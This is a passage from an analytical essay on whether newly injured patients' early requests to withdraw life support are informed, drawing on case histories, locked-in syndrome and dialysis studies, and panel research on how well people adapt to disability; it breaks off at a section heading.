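In 1993 David Patterson and colleagues argued in the *New England Journal of Medicine* against acting on early requests to withdraw life support from patients with quadriplegia. As Gerhart and Corbet report it, a patient may be unable to give informed consent straight after the injury because he first needs a "demonstrable understanding of the potential for long-term rehabilitation". Besides knowing which muscles he has lost the use of, he should learn, gradually and from several sources, about his chances of marrying and working, the likelihood of depression, and what people in his position say about their lives.

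Part of the evidence was that people hold false beliefs about life after spinal cord injury. For example, Gerhart and Corbet, citing Patterson's paper, report that people wrongly believe the injury ruins marriages and that hardly anyone works afterwards, and that they overestimate how common depression and suicide are. A patient who asks to die because he believes his wife is bound to leave him is making a mistake that someone can correct.

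Patterson and colleagues also cited the Southport study, in which Gardner and colleagues wrote that a ventilated patient's request to be allowed to die expressed unhappiness, uncertainty and suffering more often than a real wish for death. They reported that in every such case the patient later said he was glad to be alive.

That would be powerful evidence if Gardner and colleagues had said how many such cases there were. Suppose a third of these patients never change their minds. If the centre had seen three such patients, there would still be about a 30 per cent chance that all three ended up glad. If it had seen ten, the chance that all ten did would be less than 2 per cent. They also don't say how firmly the patients had asked. Their description fits a patient who says "let me die" one bad night as well as one who says it every morning for three months. Nor do they say whether any of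 those who died on the ventilator had asked too.

Patterson's standard is also more demanding than the usual test of capacity, which requires a patient to understand and appreciate the relevant facts. Nobody requires a patient who accepts a ventilator on his second day to show that he understands rehabilitation. The obvious reason to ask more of a patient who refuses is that he can't change his mind once he has died, whereas accepting leaves him free to refuse later.

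This reply works better for ventilators than for burns. Once Cowart's skin had healed enough, he could no longer die by refusing treatment, so every month of delay took away some of his power to choose. A patient who will always need a ventilator can have it switched off next year as easily as this week, so he keeps that choice while he waits, though he may hate the year. Patients who learn to breathe unaided, as the Southport survivors did, do lose that choice. Cowart was prepared to accept a delay of weeks or perhaps months when pain was not an issue.

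Gerhart and Corbet worry about patients dying from ignorance, but they don't want to take away the choice to die. They think that life may be unlivable for some newly injured people, and that experience would not change these people's minds. They are concerned about the many others who would weigh their options differently if someone described those options accurately.

### What hospitals do with early requests

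Practice varies widely. In 2013 Tim Bowers, who was thirty-two, newly married and expecting a child, fell from a tree while hunting and shattered his spine. Within hours his family had asked the doctors to bring him out of a drug-induced coma so that he could decide for himself whether to stay on the ventilator. He chose to come off it and died the day after the fall, without time to learn any of the things on Patterson's list.

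*Temporizing after Spinal Cord Injury* (Volpe, Crites and Kirschner, 2015) describes a slower approach. Mr C, aged twenty-two, dived into shallow water and lost all feeling and movement below the neck. He wanted the breathing tube out, but nobody could tell whether he wanted to die or was just uncomfortable and agitated. The staff reduced his sedation over several days, and psychiatrists assessed him. He still wanted to stop treatment, but the psychiatrists worried that he didn't grasp what dying would mean. This gap differs from the one Patterson had in mind, because a patient could know all about rehabilitation and still not grasp that he would be dead.

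Reducing the sedation was sensible because a single assessment can mislead. *Refusing Life-Sustaining Treatment after Catastrophic Injury* (1996) notes that a patient's capacity may change from hour to hour and may cover some decisions but not others. Martinez (2009), in *A Decision to Withdraw Life-Sustaining Ventilation in a Man*, considers capacity especially hard to assess when young, conscious patients make such requests in the first few months. The assessment also has to look for depression.

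Shakil, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *Factors influencing withdrawal of life-supporting treatment in cervical spinal cord injury*, examined the records of 5,070 adults who had lost all feeling and movement below a neck injury and were treated at North American trauma centres between 2017 and 2020. Doctors withdrew, withheld or limited life support for 960 of them (18.9 per cent) during the first hospital stay.

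We can't treat those 960 decisions as patients' own requests. More than half of these patients had arrived in a coma, so relatives must have made many of the decisions. The group was also much older on average than the other patients (63 against 46). But 271 of the group had been fully alert on arrival, about 11 per cent of all patients who arrived fully alert.

The hospital also mattered. After adjusting for age, injuries and other differences, Shakil and colleagues estimated that moving the same patient between two randomly chosen hospitals would typically change the odds of such a decision by a factor of about 1.5. Unrecorded differences between patients may explain some of this, but patients' wishes probably don't vary that much between hospitals. A more likely explanation is that staff present the options differently. So whether a patient lives long enough to have a later view depends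 partly on which hospital treats him.

### Larry McAfee

Larry McAfee broke his neck in a motorcycle crash in 1985 and needed a ventilator from then on. After several years in hospitals and nursing homes, he asked the Georgia courts for permission to turn off the ventilator. He won in 1989 but never turned it off.

Gerhart and Corbet attribute his change of mind to the many suggestions he received from people who had long lived with quadriplegia, and to offers of help and resources from the community. *Informing a Competent, Nonterminal Patient of All Options*, an American army training text, likewise says that he chose to live when someone offered him a more pleasant and productive way to live.

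McAfee had been paralysed for about four years when he won his case, so he had had time to adapt and was long past the point at which Patterson's objection would apply. More years in the same institutions might well have left him still wanting to die. His request seems to have depended on where and how he was living, and it changed when his living situation did.

Another explanation is that McAfee changed his mind because he had won in court. Robert White had guessed that Cowart would accept treatment once he knew he could refuse it. Cowart said White was wrong about him, but the same could have been true of McAfee. McAfee's legal victory and the offers of help came close together, so their effects can't be separated.

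David Rivlin, who also had quadriplegia, won a case similar to McAfee's in the same year. Unlike McAfee, he chose to end his life, according to *Plight of disabled overlooked in assisted suicide debate*. In the same article, the rehabilitation specialist John Banja asks how badly the health system had failed people like Rivlin. We don't know whether better care would have changed Rivlin's mind, but McAfee's case makes the question reasonable.

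The Nevada Supreme Court asked a similar question about Kenneth Bergstedt, who had lived on a ventilator for more than twenty years in his parents' care. His mother had died, his father was dying, and he was afraid of what would happen to him afterwards. The judges wanted to be sure he knew what public and private help he could get, but he died before they gave their decision. In Gerhart and Corbet's account, he knew quadriplegia better than any doctor did, and he feared it less than he feared living with it without his father.

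### Ms B

Ms B, whom the English courts never named in public, was in her early forties when bleeding in her spinal cord paralysed her from the neck down in February 2001. That spring she asked her doctors to turn off her ventilator. They were unwilling, and proposed reducing its support gradually instead. She rejected this, as well as the rehabilitation they hoped she would try. An independent psychiatrist found in August that she had mental capacity, but the ventilator stayed on.

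In March 2002 the High Court ruled in *Ms B v An NHS Hospital Trust* that Ms B had capacity and that the hospital had been treating her unlawfully. One argument against her, very close to Patterson's, was that she couldn't make an informed choice about life with quadriplegia without having tried rehabilitation. The judge, Dame Elizabeth Butler-Sloss, did not accept that she lacked capacity for this reason. Ms B moved to another hospital, which switched off the ventilator at her request, and she died the following month.

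Her request lasted for about a year, through several assessments and a court case, which rules out the usual doubts that she was still in the first shock of her injury or only wanted her doctors to listen. They also offered her a place in a rehabilitation unit, but it didn't change her mind. An alternative had changed McAfee's, although he was offered a better home, which is not the same as a place in a rehabilitation unit.

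The persistence of Ms B's wish is much weaker evidence about how she would have felt later. Cowart was still miserable after a year and took seven to find his life worth living. Ms B might also have come to find her life worth living, or she might have felt the same at fifty as she had at forty-three. Her case shows that a wish can be settled and well informed about the medical facts, but it doesn't show that her wish would have been permanent. The court didn't need to know whether it would, because it was deciding whether she had the authority to refuse.

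McAfee's wish had also persisted before it changed. A doctor who hears the same request for months has good reason to believe the patient means it, but should still find out what the patient's days are like and whether anyone can improve them. If nobody can, or if the patient has turned down the offer, as Ms B did, the chance of improvement is no longer a reason to wait.

### People with locked-in syndrome

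Locked-in syndrome paralyses nearly the whole body and takes away speech but leaves the person conscious. It usually follows a brainstem stroke. Many people with it communicate by blinking or moving their eyes up and down, and some later regain a little movement or speech.

Outsiders tend to dread locked-in syndrome. *A European survey on attitudes towards pain and end of life issues* covered 3,332 conference attendees from 33 countries, half of them doctors or other clinicians. Of those who responded, 56 per cent would not want to be kept alive in that condition, yet 75 per cent opposed withdrawing treatment from patients who were in it. If everyone answered both questions, at least 31 per cent opposed withdrawing treatment from these patients but would not want to be kept alive in the same condition themselves.

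For *A survey on self-assessed well-being in a cohort of chronic locked-in syndrome*, Bruno, Bernheim and colleagues (2011) invited 168 members of a French patients' association to fill in a questionnaire with help from a carer. Ninety-one (54 per cent) replied. The researchers excluded 26 of them because some of their answers about quality of life were missing, so the main results describe 65 people.

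They rated their well-being from −5, the worst time ever, to +5, the best time they remembered from before the stroke. Bruno and colleagues chose this scale to limit response shift, in which people change what they mean by a rating. Someone may say life is good and mean good for a person who can't move, but that is harder to do when he is comparing his life with a particular summer when he was twenty-five.

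Forty-seven of the 65 (72 per cent) gave a rating of 0 or more, which the researchers counted as happy, and their median was +3. The other 18 (28 per cent), whom the survey's title calls a "miserable minority", were unhappy, with a median of −4, close to the worst time of their lives.

Four of the 59 people who answered a question about euthanasia (7 per cent) wanted it. Euthanasia was illegal in France, which may have affected what people were willing to say. Far more, 58 per cent, did not want resuscitation if their heart stopped. That included about half of the happy group, so being happy evidently did not mean wanting doctors to prolong life by every possible means. Gardner's undecided patients combined these attitudes the other way round.

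The people invited but missing from the main results could change the proportion who are happy considerably. If all of them were unhappy, only 28 per cent of the 168 invited would be happy. If all of them were happy, the figure would be 89 per cent. Neither extreme is likely, but there are reasons to think the true figure is below 72 per cent. The 26 people left out had more pain and less education than those included, and Bruno and colleagues point out that the people who never replied may have been the worst off. Belonging to an association also suggests a stable condition and some social contact. Carers helped with the forms, which may have made it harder for people to admit they were miserable.

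Pain is common among people with locked-in syndrome. In *French Survey on Pain Perception and Management in Patients with Locked-In Syndrome*, 25 of 51 people reported pain, and most of them had not told clinical staff. If people in pain do not complete a survey, its results will leave out a sizeable group whose suffering may also be missing from their medical notes.

People who had been locked in for longer were more likely to be happy. Adaptation is the natural explanation, but a survey done at one time can't distinguish it from another explanation that Bruno and colleagues acknowledge. Unhappy people might die sooner, from complications or because doctors treat them less vigorously, and then the long-term survivors would be happier even if nobody's mood had ever changed.

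The researchers recommend a moratorium on early requests to die until the patient's well-being has reached a steady state, which they say may take as long as a year. Their data raise doubts about that limit. Everyone in the sample had been locked in for more than a year, with a median of eight years, yet those who had been locked in longer were happier. If adaptation explains this, it continues well past the first year, but if the explanation is early deaths, the link with time is no evidence that waiting helps. A year may still be a fair compromise between a patient's present wishes and his possible future ones, but it needs a defence on those grounds.

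### The same people, asked twice

Rousseau, Baumstarck and colleagues (2015), in *Quality of life in patients with locked-in syndrome*, did survey the same people twice. They worked with the same French association, so some of their patients may also have taken part in Bruno's survey. In 2007 they sent questionnaires to 197 people, and 67 replied. In 2013 they wrote to those 67 again, and 39 replied.

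Thirty people rated their lives both times, on the same scale Bruno used. Eleven people's ratings rose, ten stayed the same and nine fell. The researchers knew of only two deaths among the original 67, so early deaths are unlikely to explain the overall stability, though the loss of people who stopped replying might.

Two people had wanted euthanasia in 2007. Rousseau and colleagues report a later answer from only one of them, who no longer wanted it. Wishes also changed in the other direction. Of the 23 people who had wanted resuscitation in 2007, only 15 still did six years later.

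These patients had already been locked in for a median of seven years when the study began. Cowart was calling his life worth living by that long after his injury, so the study covers roughly the period after his change of mind. It shows that a fairly good life with locked-in syndrome can last, but it can't show what the same people thought in intensive care.

To find out how often patients who ask to die early on later approve of having been treated, researchers would need to record the requests in the first weeks, along with the patients' reasons and the doctors' responses, and question the patients again after one year and after five or ten. They would also need to distinguish patients who changed their minds in hospital and accepted treatment from those whose doctors overrode them to the end. Both groups might later say they were glad to be alive, but only the second could say whether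 they approved of being overruled. The study would still miss patients who died because their doctors honoured their requests, as studies of burn survivors do.

Gardner's Southport patients come closest to this, but his claim about their early requests is one sentence long and gives no count. McAfee's change of mind is much better documented, but he won his case before deciding to live, so he was never overruled.

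## Why outsiders and new patients expect more misery than patients report

Emergency staff expect life after a spinal cord injury to be far worse than people with the injury report. Either the staff misjudge life with the injury or the survivors overstate how well they are doing, and a doctor who quotes survivors to a new patient needs to know which is true.

### The interviews behind the paradox

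In *The disability paradox*, Albrecht and Devlieger (1999) interviewed 153 people with disabilities. Of those with moderate to serious disabilities, 54.3 per cent said they had a good or excellent quality of life.

Just over half the group called their lives good, which is surprising only because outsiders would have guessed fewer. According to *The silver linings of Parkinson's disease* (Alonso-Canovas, Voeten and colleagues, 2022), the respondents who took a darker view often reported pain and fatigue. An outsider who pictures a disability is more likely to think of a wheelchair than of pain or fatigue, but someone who uses a wheelchair and has no pain may well be better off than someone who walks in constant pain.

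Mavaddat, Sadler and colleagues (2021), in *What underlies the difference between self-reported health and disability after stroke?*, interviewed 28 people in England four to six months after a stroke. Eight rated their health good or excellent despite significant physical disability. They reported few symptoms, set themselves exercises and had people around them who encouraged them. Seven others had little disability left but rated their health fair or poor, and they tended to talk about pain, tiredness and worry about the future. Nobody in the sample had both a significant disability and a poor opinion of their health, so the interviews can't show why some disabled people do well and others do badly.

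Albrecht and Devlieger explained the good ratings by arguing that a disabled person has a good life when her body, mind and spirit are in balance with one another and with the people and places around her. "Spirit" here covers religious faith and any sense of purpose beyond oneself.

The balance explanation seems hard to disprove, because a paralysed man with a strong faith can be said to have found a balance if he is content and to have failed to find one if he is miserable. People also don't necessarily arrive at an answer by balancing anything. Mavaddat and colleagues quote a woman in her late eighties who was delighted with the friends and carers who came in all day, because they had such lovely chats. She named something good in her life without weighing it against the use of her limbs.

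If most people answer this way, the gap between outsiders and patients is easier to explain. An outsider imagining the disability starts from his present life and subtracts what he would lose, while someone who has had it for years describes what is in her life now and may leave out much of what she lost.

But this also makes her answer depend on what the question prompts her to think about. Alonso-Canovas and colleagues asked on social media whether there was any upside to having Parkinson's disease. Of 138 answers, most of them from people with the disease, 82 per cent described something positive. The same article cites another study of patients and caregivers that also asked about positive aspects, but only 5.5 per cent of responses were positive. Alonso-Canovas and colleagues acknowledge that people who felt depressed or angry probably did not reply to their question, and that their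 percentages are unlikely to hold for patients in general.

### Whether patients misreport

In *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis*, Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues (2005) listed several reasons patients might overrate their lives, then tested for them. Patients may want to please the people who look after them, or fear losing help if they complain. They may have got into the habit of dwelling on the better parts of the day. Even candid patients can misjudge their lives, because people summing up a long period give too much weight to its best moments and its end, and too little to how long the dull or unpleasant stretches lasted.

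The stroke interviews give some reason to be cautious about patients' reports. Of the eight people who called their health good or excellent despite significant disability, five had moderate or severe scores on an anxiety questionnaire. They may have been sincere, since an anxious person can still think her general health is good. But a researcher who asked only about health would have missed the anxiety.

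Graham replies that even if some disabled people overrate their lives, it is very implausible that a person who says her life is good would be better off dead. Small exaggerations would therefore matter a good deal to a health economist but much less to a doctor whose patient wants to die. This reply doesn't address patients who say their lives are bad, and every large survey includes some.

Response shift can affect even sincere ratings, and Bruno and colleagues tried to limit it in their survey of people with locked-in syndrome. The term covers two changes with quite different consequences.

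One possible explanation is that patients come to use the rating scale differently. A man who breaks his wrist might rate the pain seven out of ten. If he breaks it again after a year on a burn ward, he might rate the same pain three. The lower number is misleading, because the wrist hurts just as much. If patients' ratings of their lives rise for this reason, their lives haven't improved.

What a person cares about can also change after an injury. A pianist who loses her fingers may be miserable for two years and then find that she cares much more about her granddaughter than about music. When she calls her life good, she is judging it by different things than before, but she can still be right.

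For *A Matter of Taste?* (2015), Pols and Limburg studied people in the Netherlands with ALS, a disease that progressively paralyses the muscles and kills half of those who have it within three years of diagnosis. Many eventually need a feeding tube through the wall of the stomach. Early on, patients saw the tube as a symbol of their decline. Later, when swallowing had become exhausting and frightening, the tube relieved their complaints and worries. A patient who rated the tube badly at first and well later would have been right both times, because her body and her concerns had changed. Some patients refused the tube throughout because they felt it was disfiguring, while others did not care how it looked.

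Patients felt strongly about choosing when to have the tube. Researchers at the same hospital planned a trial in which half the patients would choose the timing themselves and doctors would choose for the rest. The trial never took place because patients wouldn't enrol and risk having a doctor decide.

### Asking for moods at random moments

Riis and colleagues tried to keep faulty memory and politeness from distorting people's reports of their mood. They gave 49 dialysis patients and 49 healthy people a handheld computer to carry for a week, matching each patient with a healthy person of the same sex and race and of similar age and education. For most of them, the computer beeped at a random moment in every ninety-minute stretch of the day, and they tapped a button to rate how they had felt just before the beep, from −2 (very unpleasant) to +2 (very pleasant). The patients had kidney failure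 and had been on dialysis for an average of 3.3 years. They typically spent about three hours on a machine three times a week, and had to follow a strict diet and drink very little.

At the end of the week, everyone read a description of life on dialysis and estimated how much of their time they would spend in each mood if they lived that way. The healthy people imagined that they had been on dialysis for at least a year. The patients also estimated what their moods would have been if they had never had kidney trouble.

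| Average mood, from −2 to +2 | Dialysis patients | Healthy people |
|---|---|---|
| Measured during the week | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| The same week, as they remembered it | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| A typical week, as they estimated it at the end | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Life on dialysis, as they imagined it | 0.63 | −0.38 |
| Life without kidney disease, as they imagined it | 1.16 | – |

The patients' moods were nearly as good as their partners'. The difference of 0.13 could be due to chance, and the figures are compatible with a true difference of up to about 0.3. The healthy people expected their moods to be more than a point worse in a week on dialysis than in their own typical week. They also expected bad moods to outweigh good ones, so they were wrong about both whether life on dialysis is pleasant and how pleasant it is.

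Riis and colleagues found no sign that the patients were exaggerating their happiness. The patients remembered the week almost exactly as they had recorded it, while the healthy people remembered theirs as worse than they had recorded. The healthy people's error may explain a small part of the gap, since people who underrate their own lives will probably underrate other people's too.

According to the last line of the table, the patients thought they would have averaged 1.16 with healthy kidneys, well above what healthy people reported. After years of feeling about as well as healthy people, they still believed that the illness had made them much less happy. So going through adaptation doesn't teach people to recognise it, as Andrea Rubin's dread of quadriplegia also suggests.

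Only 35 per cent of the eligible patients agreed to take part, which could have biased the results if gloomier patients were more likely to decline. Many of those who declined answered a single question about their typical mood. Their average was 0.74, very close to that of the patients who carried the computers. This is reassuring, though a single answer given during a dialysis session isn't the same measurement as a week of mood ratings prompted by a computer.

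Response shift is harder to exclude. A patient may tap "very pleasant" for a feeling that a healthy person would call slightly pleasant. Riis and colleagues doubt this explanation because some of them had earlier found that the gap between patients and outsiders grew when the scales had more clearly defined points. If vague scales had been creating the gap, clearer ones should have shrunk it.

Even if the mood measurements are accurate, they come from people with a condition far milder than Cowart's. All of the patients had been on dialysis for at least three months, and they reported little pain. People also care about things other than mood. Riis and colleagues mention meaning, achievement and identity, which someone may fear losing even if his mood recovers. A sailor could correctly predict his mood on dialysis and still dread it because it would end his life at sea.

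### Two ways to get a disability wrong

The healthy people in the dialysis study had a fair description of the treatment, and the patients' own estimates suggest that it was accurate. They still expected more misery than patients reported, and psychologists have two main explanations for this.

A focusing illusion occurs when people overrate one changed feature of a life because their attention is fixed on it. A man asked to imagine being paralysed from the waist down thinks about stairs, the wheelchair and going to the toilet. He doesn't think about the football results, his sister's divorce or supper, although these would fill many of his hours whether or not he was paralysed. Wilson and Gilbert (2005) call the same tendency focalism and suspect that it is a very common source of exaggerated forecasts.

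The other mistake is to neglect adaptation. Wilson and Gilbert describe a sequence in which people notice an event that matters to them, react to it, explain it and then adapt. When people look ahead, they fail to see how readily they will make sense of the event, so they expect their reaction to last. Damschroder, Zikmund-Fisher and Ubel (2005) similarly suggest, in *The impact of considering adaptation in health state valuation*, that outsiders picture the onset of a condition, with its early difficulties, and don't consider what happens afterwards.

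Someone can make either mistake without the other. A woman imagining blindness might remember that she would still have friends, music and a job, but assume that the grief of the first month would last forever. Her sister might be sure that people adapt, but think only of the books she could no longer read. Both would expect too much misery, but different advice would help them.

### Which mistake can people correct?

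The obvious way to counter a focusing illusion is to make people think about the rest of life. Wilson and Gilbert report that football supporters who first thought carefully about everything else that would demand their attention expected a win or a loss to affect their happiness less. *Cognitive determinants of affective forecasting errors* describes one version in which people first filled in a questionnaire about how much time they would spend on various daily activities and then made their forecast. In a later experiment, the full questionnaire worked better than a weaker prompt.

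The results have been different for disability. *Misimagining the unimaginable* (Ubel, Schwarz and colleagues, 2005) reviewed the ways people overestimate the emotional impact of illness and disability. In the same year, Ubel, Loewenstein and Christopher Jepson published experiments that tried to correct each mistake separately. Some participants did an exercise meant to make them consider the many parts of life that a disability affects less than one might think. Others recalled an upsetting event from their past, considered whether their feelings about it had grown stronger or weaker, and then thought about how their feelings about a disability might change with time.

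The exercise on adaptation raised people's estimates of life with a disability, but the exercise on attention did not. Riis and colleagues, whose team included all three of these researchers, also cite two earlier studies as evidence that the focusing illusion is the less plausible explanation for why outsiders underrate patients' lives.

The diary exercise fails for disability because losing the ability to walk affects far more of daily life than a lost match does. A supporter who goes through his diary after a loss finds that almost nothing in it has changed. A man who does the same while imagining that he can't walk will notice the bus, the shower, the shopping and his friend's second-floor flat, so thinking about more of his life makes him gloomier. The exercise would help only if he also saw how people manage these things, which somebody who has never used a wheelchair mostly doesn't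 know.

The success also calls for some caution, because people asked to think about how feelings fade can guess which way their answers are supposed to move. A higher estimate also isn't necessarily more accurate. An exercise that raised everyone's forecast by the same amount would help those who were too gloomy but mislead anyone whose fears were justified. The participants were also healthy and had time to reflect. Asking a student how she got over a bereavement may not have the same effect as asking a burn patient who is due back in the tank that afternoon.

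Still, the difference suggests that hospital staff might help a newly paralysed patient by asking how he came through the worst thing that had happened to him before, or by arranging a visit from someone who can describe both her third week and her third year in a wheelchair. Telling him that he will still enjoy his supper probably won't achieve much.

### Permanent and temporary colostomies

*The Many Faces of Hedonic Adaptation* argues that judgement, background assumptions, ways of coping and a person's surroundings all play a part in adaptation, and that social scientists have relied too heavily on comparing it to the way people stop noticing a smell after exposure. A study of bowel surgery supports this view.

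In a colostomy, surgeons bring part of the bowel to an opening in the abdomen, where it empties into a bag. Some colostomies are permanent, while others may be reversed by a second operation. In *Happily Hopeless* (2009), Smith, Loewenstein and colleagues predicted that patients with no hope of a reversal would adapt better, even though anyone would choose a temporary colostomy.

The researchers approached 107 patients at the University of Michigan who had just had a colostomy or a similar operation on the small bowel. The main comparison began with 71 people, of whom 30 said their operation was permanent and 41 said it was reversible. These patients filled in questionnaires one week, one month and six months after leaving hospital. One measure was their average agreement with statements such as "In most ways my life is close to my ideal". The other was where they placed themselves on a ladder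 from the worst to the best life possible for them.

| Average score | One week | Six months |
|---|---|---|
| Life satisfaction (1–7), permanent | 4.06 | 4.52 |
| Life satisfaction (1–7), reversible | 4.44 | 3.95 |
| Ladder (0–10), permanent | 5.57 | 6.89 |
| Ladder (0–10), reversible | 5.80 | 5.29 |

The two groups had about the same trouble with leaks and other symptoms, and it grew slightly in both, but only the permanent group became more satisfied. Satisfaction fell in the reversible group by an amount small enough to be chance, so it is safer to conclude that these patients failed to improve than that hope made them worse.

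Smith and colleagues suggest several reasons why people may adapt less to a loss that could be reversed. Accepting a loss hurts, and people may put it off while they think they might not have to. They may not want to make the effort to get used to an ostomy bag that will be removed within months. Or the thought of the life they hope to get back may make the present one look worse.

The study was small and lost patients as it went on, so only 19 permanent and 14 temporary patients gave both first and last scores. The researchers also could not assign patients to groups at random. Eighteen of the 30 permanent patients had cancer, compared with seven of the 41 temporary ones, and people who have just had a tumour removed may feel better for reasons unrelated to the bag. Smith and colleagues adjusted for the cause of the operation, but with groups this small and uneven, the adjustment may not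 fully correct for the difference.

The temporary group's low scores could also reflect disappointment at still waiting for a reversal, more than the hope of one. Thirteen members of the group reported at six months that they had already had their reversal, and Smith and colleagues rightly dropped their scores, since they no longer had a colostomy. Some of those still waiting may have had complications, or may have expected the second operation months earlier. The researchers checked that the patients who stayed and those who left had been about equally satisfied at the start, but this can't rule out later disappointment.

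If the finding is right, it complicates the advice to give a new patient time. Someone whose doctors say "try it for a year and then decide" may treat the year as provisional, as the patients waiting for a reversal seem to have done. This is a guess, because those patients were hoping to recover, not to be allowed to die. Larry McAfee's case is evidence against it, since he chose to live after a court had given him the right to end his life support. Knowing that they cannot escape their situation may help people adapt, but it was not enough for Cowart in the years after he left hospital.

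### What new patients themselves expect

Nearly everyone who made a gloomy forecast in these studies was healthy, and the survey of emergency staff left open whether newly injured patients are as pessimistic. Peeters, Smith and colleagues (2011), in *After Adversity Strikes*, knew of no research on this question and saw arguments on both sides. People feeling a strong emotion find it hard to imagine feeling it less, which should make new patients too gloomy. But new patients may also have already noticed themselves beginning to adapt.

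One study followed people who had just lost a limb. Soon after going home, on average 45 days after the operation, the patients rated their well-being at about 56 on a scale of 0 to 100 and predicted that it would rise to 63 in three months. Three months later it was still 56. They had also expected to be more active and in better health, but reported no significant improvement in either. These patients expected more recovery than they got, the opposite of the mistake healthy outsiders make.

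A second study, of colostomy patients, found much the same thing. The patients predicted that their well-being would rise by ten points in the first month. It rose by about four, but afterwards they remembered a rise of nine. They seem to have believed that people get better after surgery, and to have remembered the month to fit that belief.

That false memory can mislead anyone who relies on survivors' stories. A person who says "I felt terrible at first and now I'm fine" may be describing her present state accurately but misremembering how she felt at first. Only ratings made at both times can show how much she changed.

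This second study seems to draw on the same patients as *Happily Hopeless*, since both recruited 107 people at the same hospital and excluded 11 of them. Yet Peeters and colleagues found no differences between permanent and temporary colostomies that came near significance. The two results don't strictly contradict each other, because Peeters and colleagues used a broader measure of well-being, which included mood, and were mainly comparing forecasts with outcomes. But the effect in *Happily Hopeless* needs independent replication before anyone relies much on it, because it faded when the same team changed the measure.

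These new patients may not resemble someone like Cowart. They had agreed to fill in questionnaires about their future, and nothing suggests that any of them was asking to die. Most of the amputees had lost a limb after a gradual illness, and these patients expected the large improvement, of nearly eleven points. Those who had lost a limb suddenly, the closest group in either study to accident victims, expected a rise of only about two. But there were only about ten of them, and the colostomy patients tended to show the opposite pattern.

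The forecasts also covered only months, whereas a patient who refuses treatment is judging what his life would be like for decades. He could easily be too hopeful about the next few months and still be too pessimistic about the next twenty years.

There is good evidence that healthy people overestimate the misery of disability, at least for conditions like kidney failure, but this doesn't by itself show that new patients do too. A doctor who assures a recent amputee that people usually expect too much misery may be correcting a mistake the patient hasn't made. The patient may already expect to feel better in three months, and nobody will have warned him that he might not.

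## Studies that follow the same people into disability

Whether a newly injured patient is too hopeful or too gloomy about the next twenty years depends on how people like him fare. *Lottery Winners and Accident Victims* (1978), the study most often cited on this, doesn't show that people paralyzed in accidents end up about as happy as others, although it is famous for that finding.

### Lottery winners and accident victims

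The psychologists Philip Brickman, Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman interviewed 22 people who had won large sums in the Illinois lottery, 29 people paralysed in accidents, and 22 controls. Each person rated how happy they were now, had been earlier in life, and expected to be in a couple of years.

| Average happiness, from 0 to 5 | Lottery winners | Controls | Accident victims |
|---|---|---|---|
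| Now | 4.00 | 3.82 | 2.96 |
| Earlier, as they remembered it | 3.77 | 3.32 | 4.41 |
| In the future, as they expected it | 4.20 | 4.14 | 4.32 |

The accident victims were nearly a point less happy than the controls. Yet many writers cite the study as proof that paralysed people are as happy as everyone else. The economists Oswald and Powdthavee (2007) point out in *Does Happiness Adapt?* that the paper contains no such claim, and that the gap was too large to put down to chance. Perhaps the mistake spread because the victims' average was above the middle of the scale, when most people would have guessed far below it.

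The groups were tiny, but the bigger problem is that the researchers saw each person only once. A single score can't show how far someone's happiness fell or whether it has since recovered. The victims' memories can't replace an earlier measurement, because they remembered their past as much happier than the controls remembered theirs. The past probably looked better from a rehabilitation ward, much as the dialysis patients in the previous section overrated life with healthy kidneys, though the victims may have been unusually happy before their accidents.

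A panel study avoids this by interviewing the same large sample every year, whatever happens to them. Some of them become disabled, and researchers already have their answers from before the disability. Germany has run such a survey since 1984, Britain since 1991 and Australia since 2001. But few people in a general sample suffer any particular injury, so researchers have to group very different disabilities together.

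### The size of the fall

In a 2007 paper, the psychologist Richard Lucas used the German and British panels to follow people who acquired a long-term disability. The surveys covered 679 Germans for an average of about seven years before the disability and seven after, and 272 Britons for about three and a half years before and five after. Their life satisfaction fell by between 0.40 and 1.27 standard deviations, depending on the survey and how severe the disability was. On the British 1-to-7 scale, that would be between half a point and 1.7 points. Lucas found little recovery afterwards. The Association for Psychological Science's *Life's Ups and Downs May Stick* quotes his general conclusion from panel data: "Happiness levels do change, adaptation is not inevitable, and life events do matter."

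Oswald and Powdthavee, who wanted to help judges set compensation for injuries, used the same two panels and found much more recovery. In the British data, they followed 61 people who became too disabled to work and remained so for at least two more years. Their average satisfaction was about 4.8 in each of the two years beforehand, 3.7 in the year they became disabled, and 4.1 two years later.

Chance is very unlikely to explain the fall, but it could explain the rise from 3.7 to 4.1. With only 61 people, chance alone would produce a difference that large more than a quarter of the time. The authors also looked at ten people whose disability began with an accident, the closest cases in the survey to Cowart's. Their scores fell by nearly two points and regained slightly more than half of that within two years, but ten people are too few to establish much.

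### The adapted fraction

To compare results like these, it helps to have a number for how much of a loss people recover. Define the adapted fraction as

1 − (lasting loss ÷ first loss).

Suppose a woman's satisfaction falls from 7.0 to 5.8 when she becomes disabled and later settles at 6.2. Her initial loss is 1.2 and her lasting loss is 0.8, so the adapted fraction is 1 − 0.8/1.2, or one third. The fraction is 1 if satisfaction recovers completely, 0 if it doesn't recover at all, and negative if it keeps falling.

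The raw averages for the 61 people give an adapted fraction of about 36 per cent. Oswald and Powdthavee's main estimates come from larger samples and adjust for factors such as age, marriage and income. They class a person as severely disabled if he or she is unable to do one or more of four things: housework, climbing stairs, dressing, or walking for ten minutes. Someone moderately disabled can do all four but can't work. The table applies the formula to these estimates, using the loss after three years of disability as the lasting loss.

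| Group and method | First loss | Lasting loss | Adapted fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, moderate, each person compared with himself | 0.41 | 0.20 | 52% |
| Britain, severe, each person compared with himself | 0.60 | 0.41 | 33% |
| Britain, severe, the same but only people who answered every year | 0.64 | 0.23 | 64% |
| Britain, severe, partly comparing different people | 0.96 | 1.06 | −10% |
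| Germany, any disability, each person compared with himself (scale 0–10) | 0.32 | 0.13 | 60% |

The three estimates of recovery among severely disabled Britons range from slightly below zero to nearly two thirds. All three come from the same two economists and the same survey, so quoting a single percentage for adaptation to disability leaves out most of the uncertainty.

The adapted fraction also depends on the starting point used. The 61 people averaged 4.8 before they became disabled, while people without a disability averaged about 5.3. Some of the 61 may always have been less satisfied than most. Others were probably already ill and becoming less satisfied before they stopped work. If their true starting point was 5.3, the first loss was 1.6 and the lasting loss 1.2, so the adapted fraction drops from 36 to 25 per cent.

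An annual interview can produce the opposite error. Someone injured in January and interviewed in October has had nine months to adapt, so the survey misses their lowest point and some of their recovery.

### Why Lucas found less recovery

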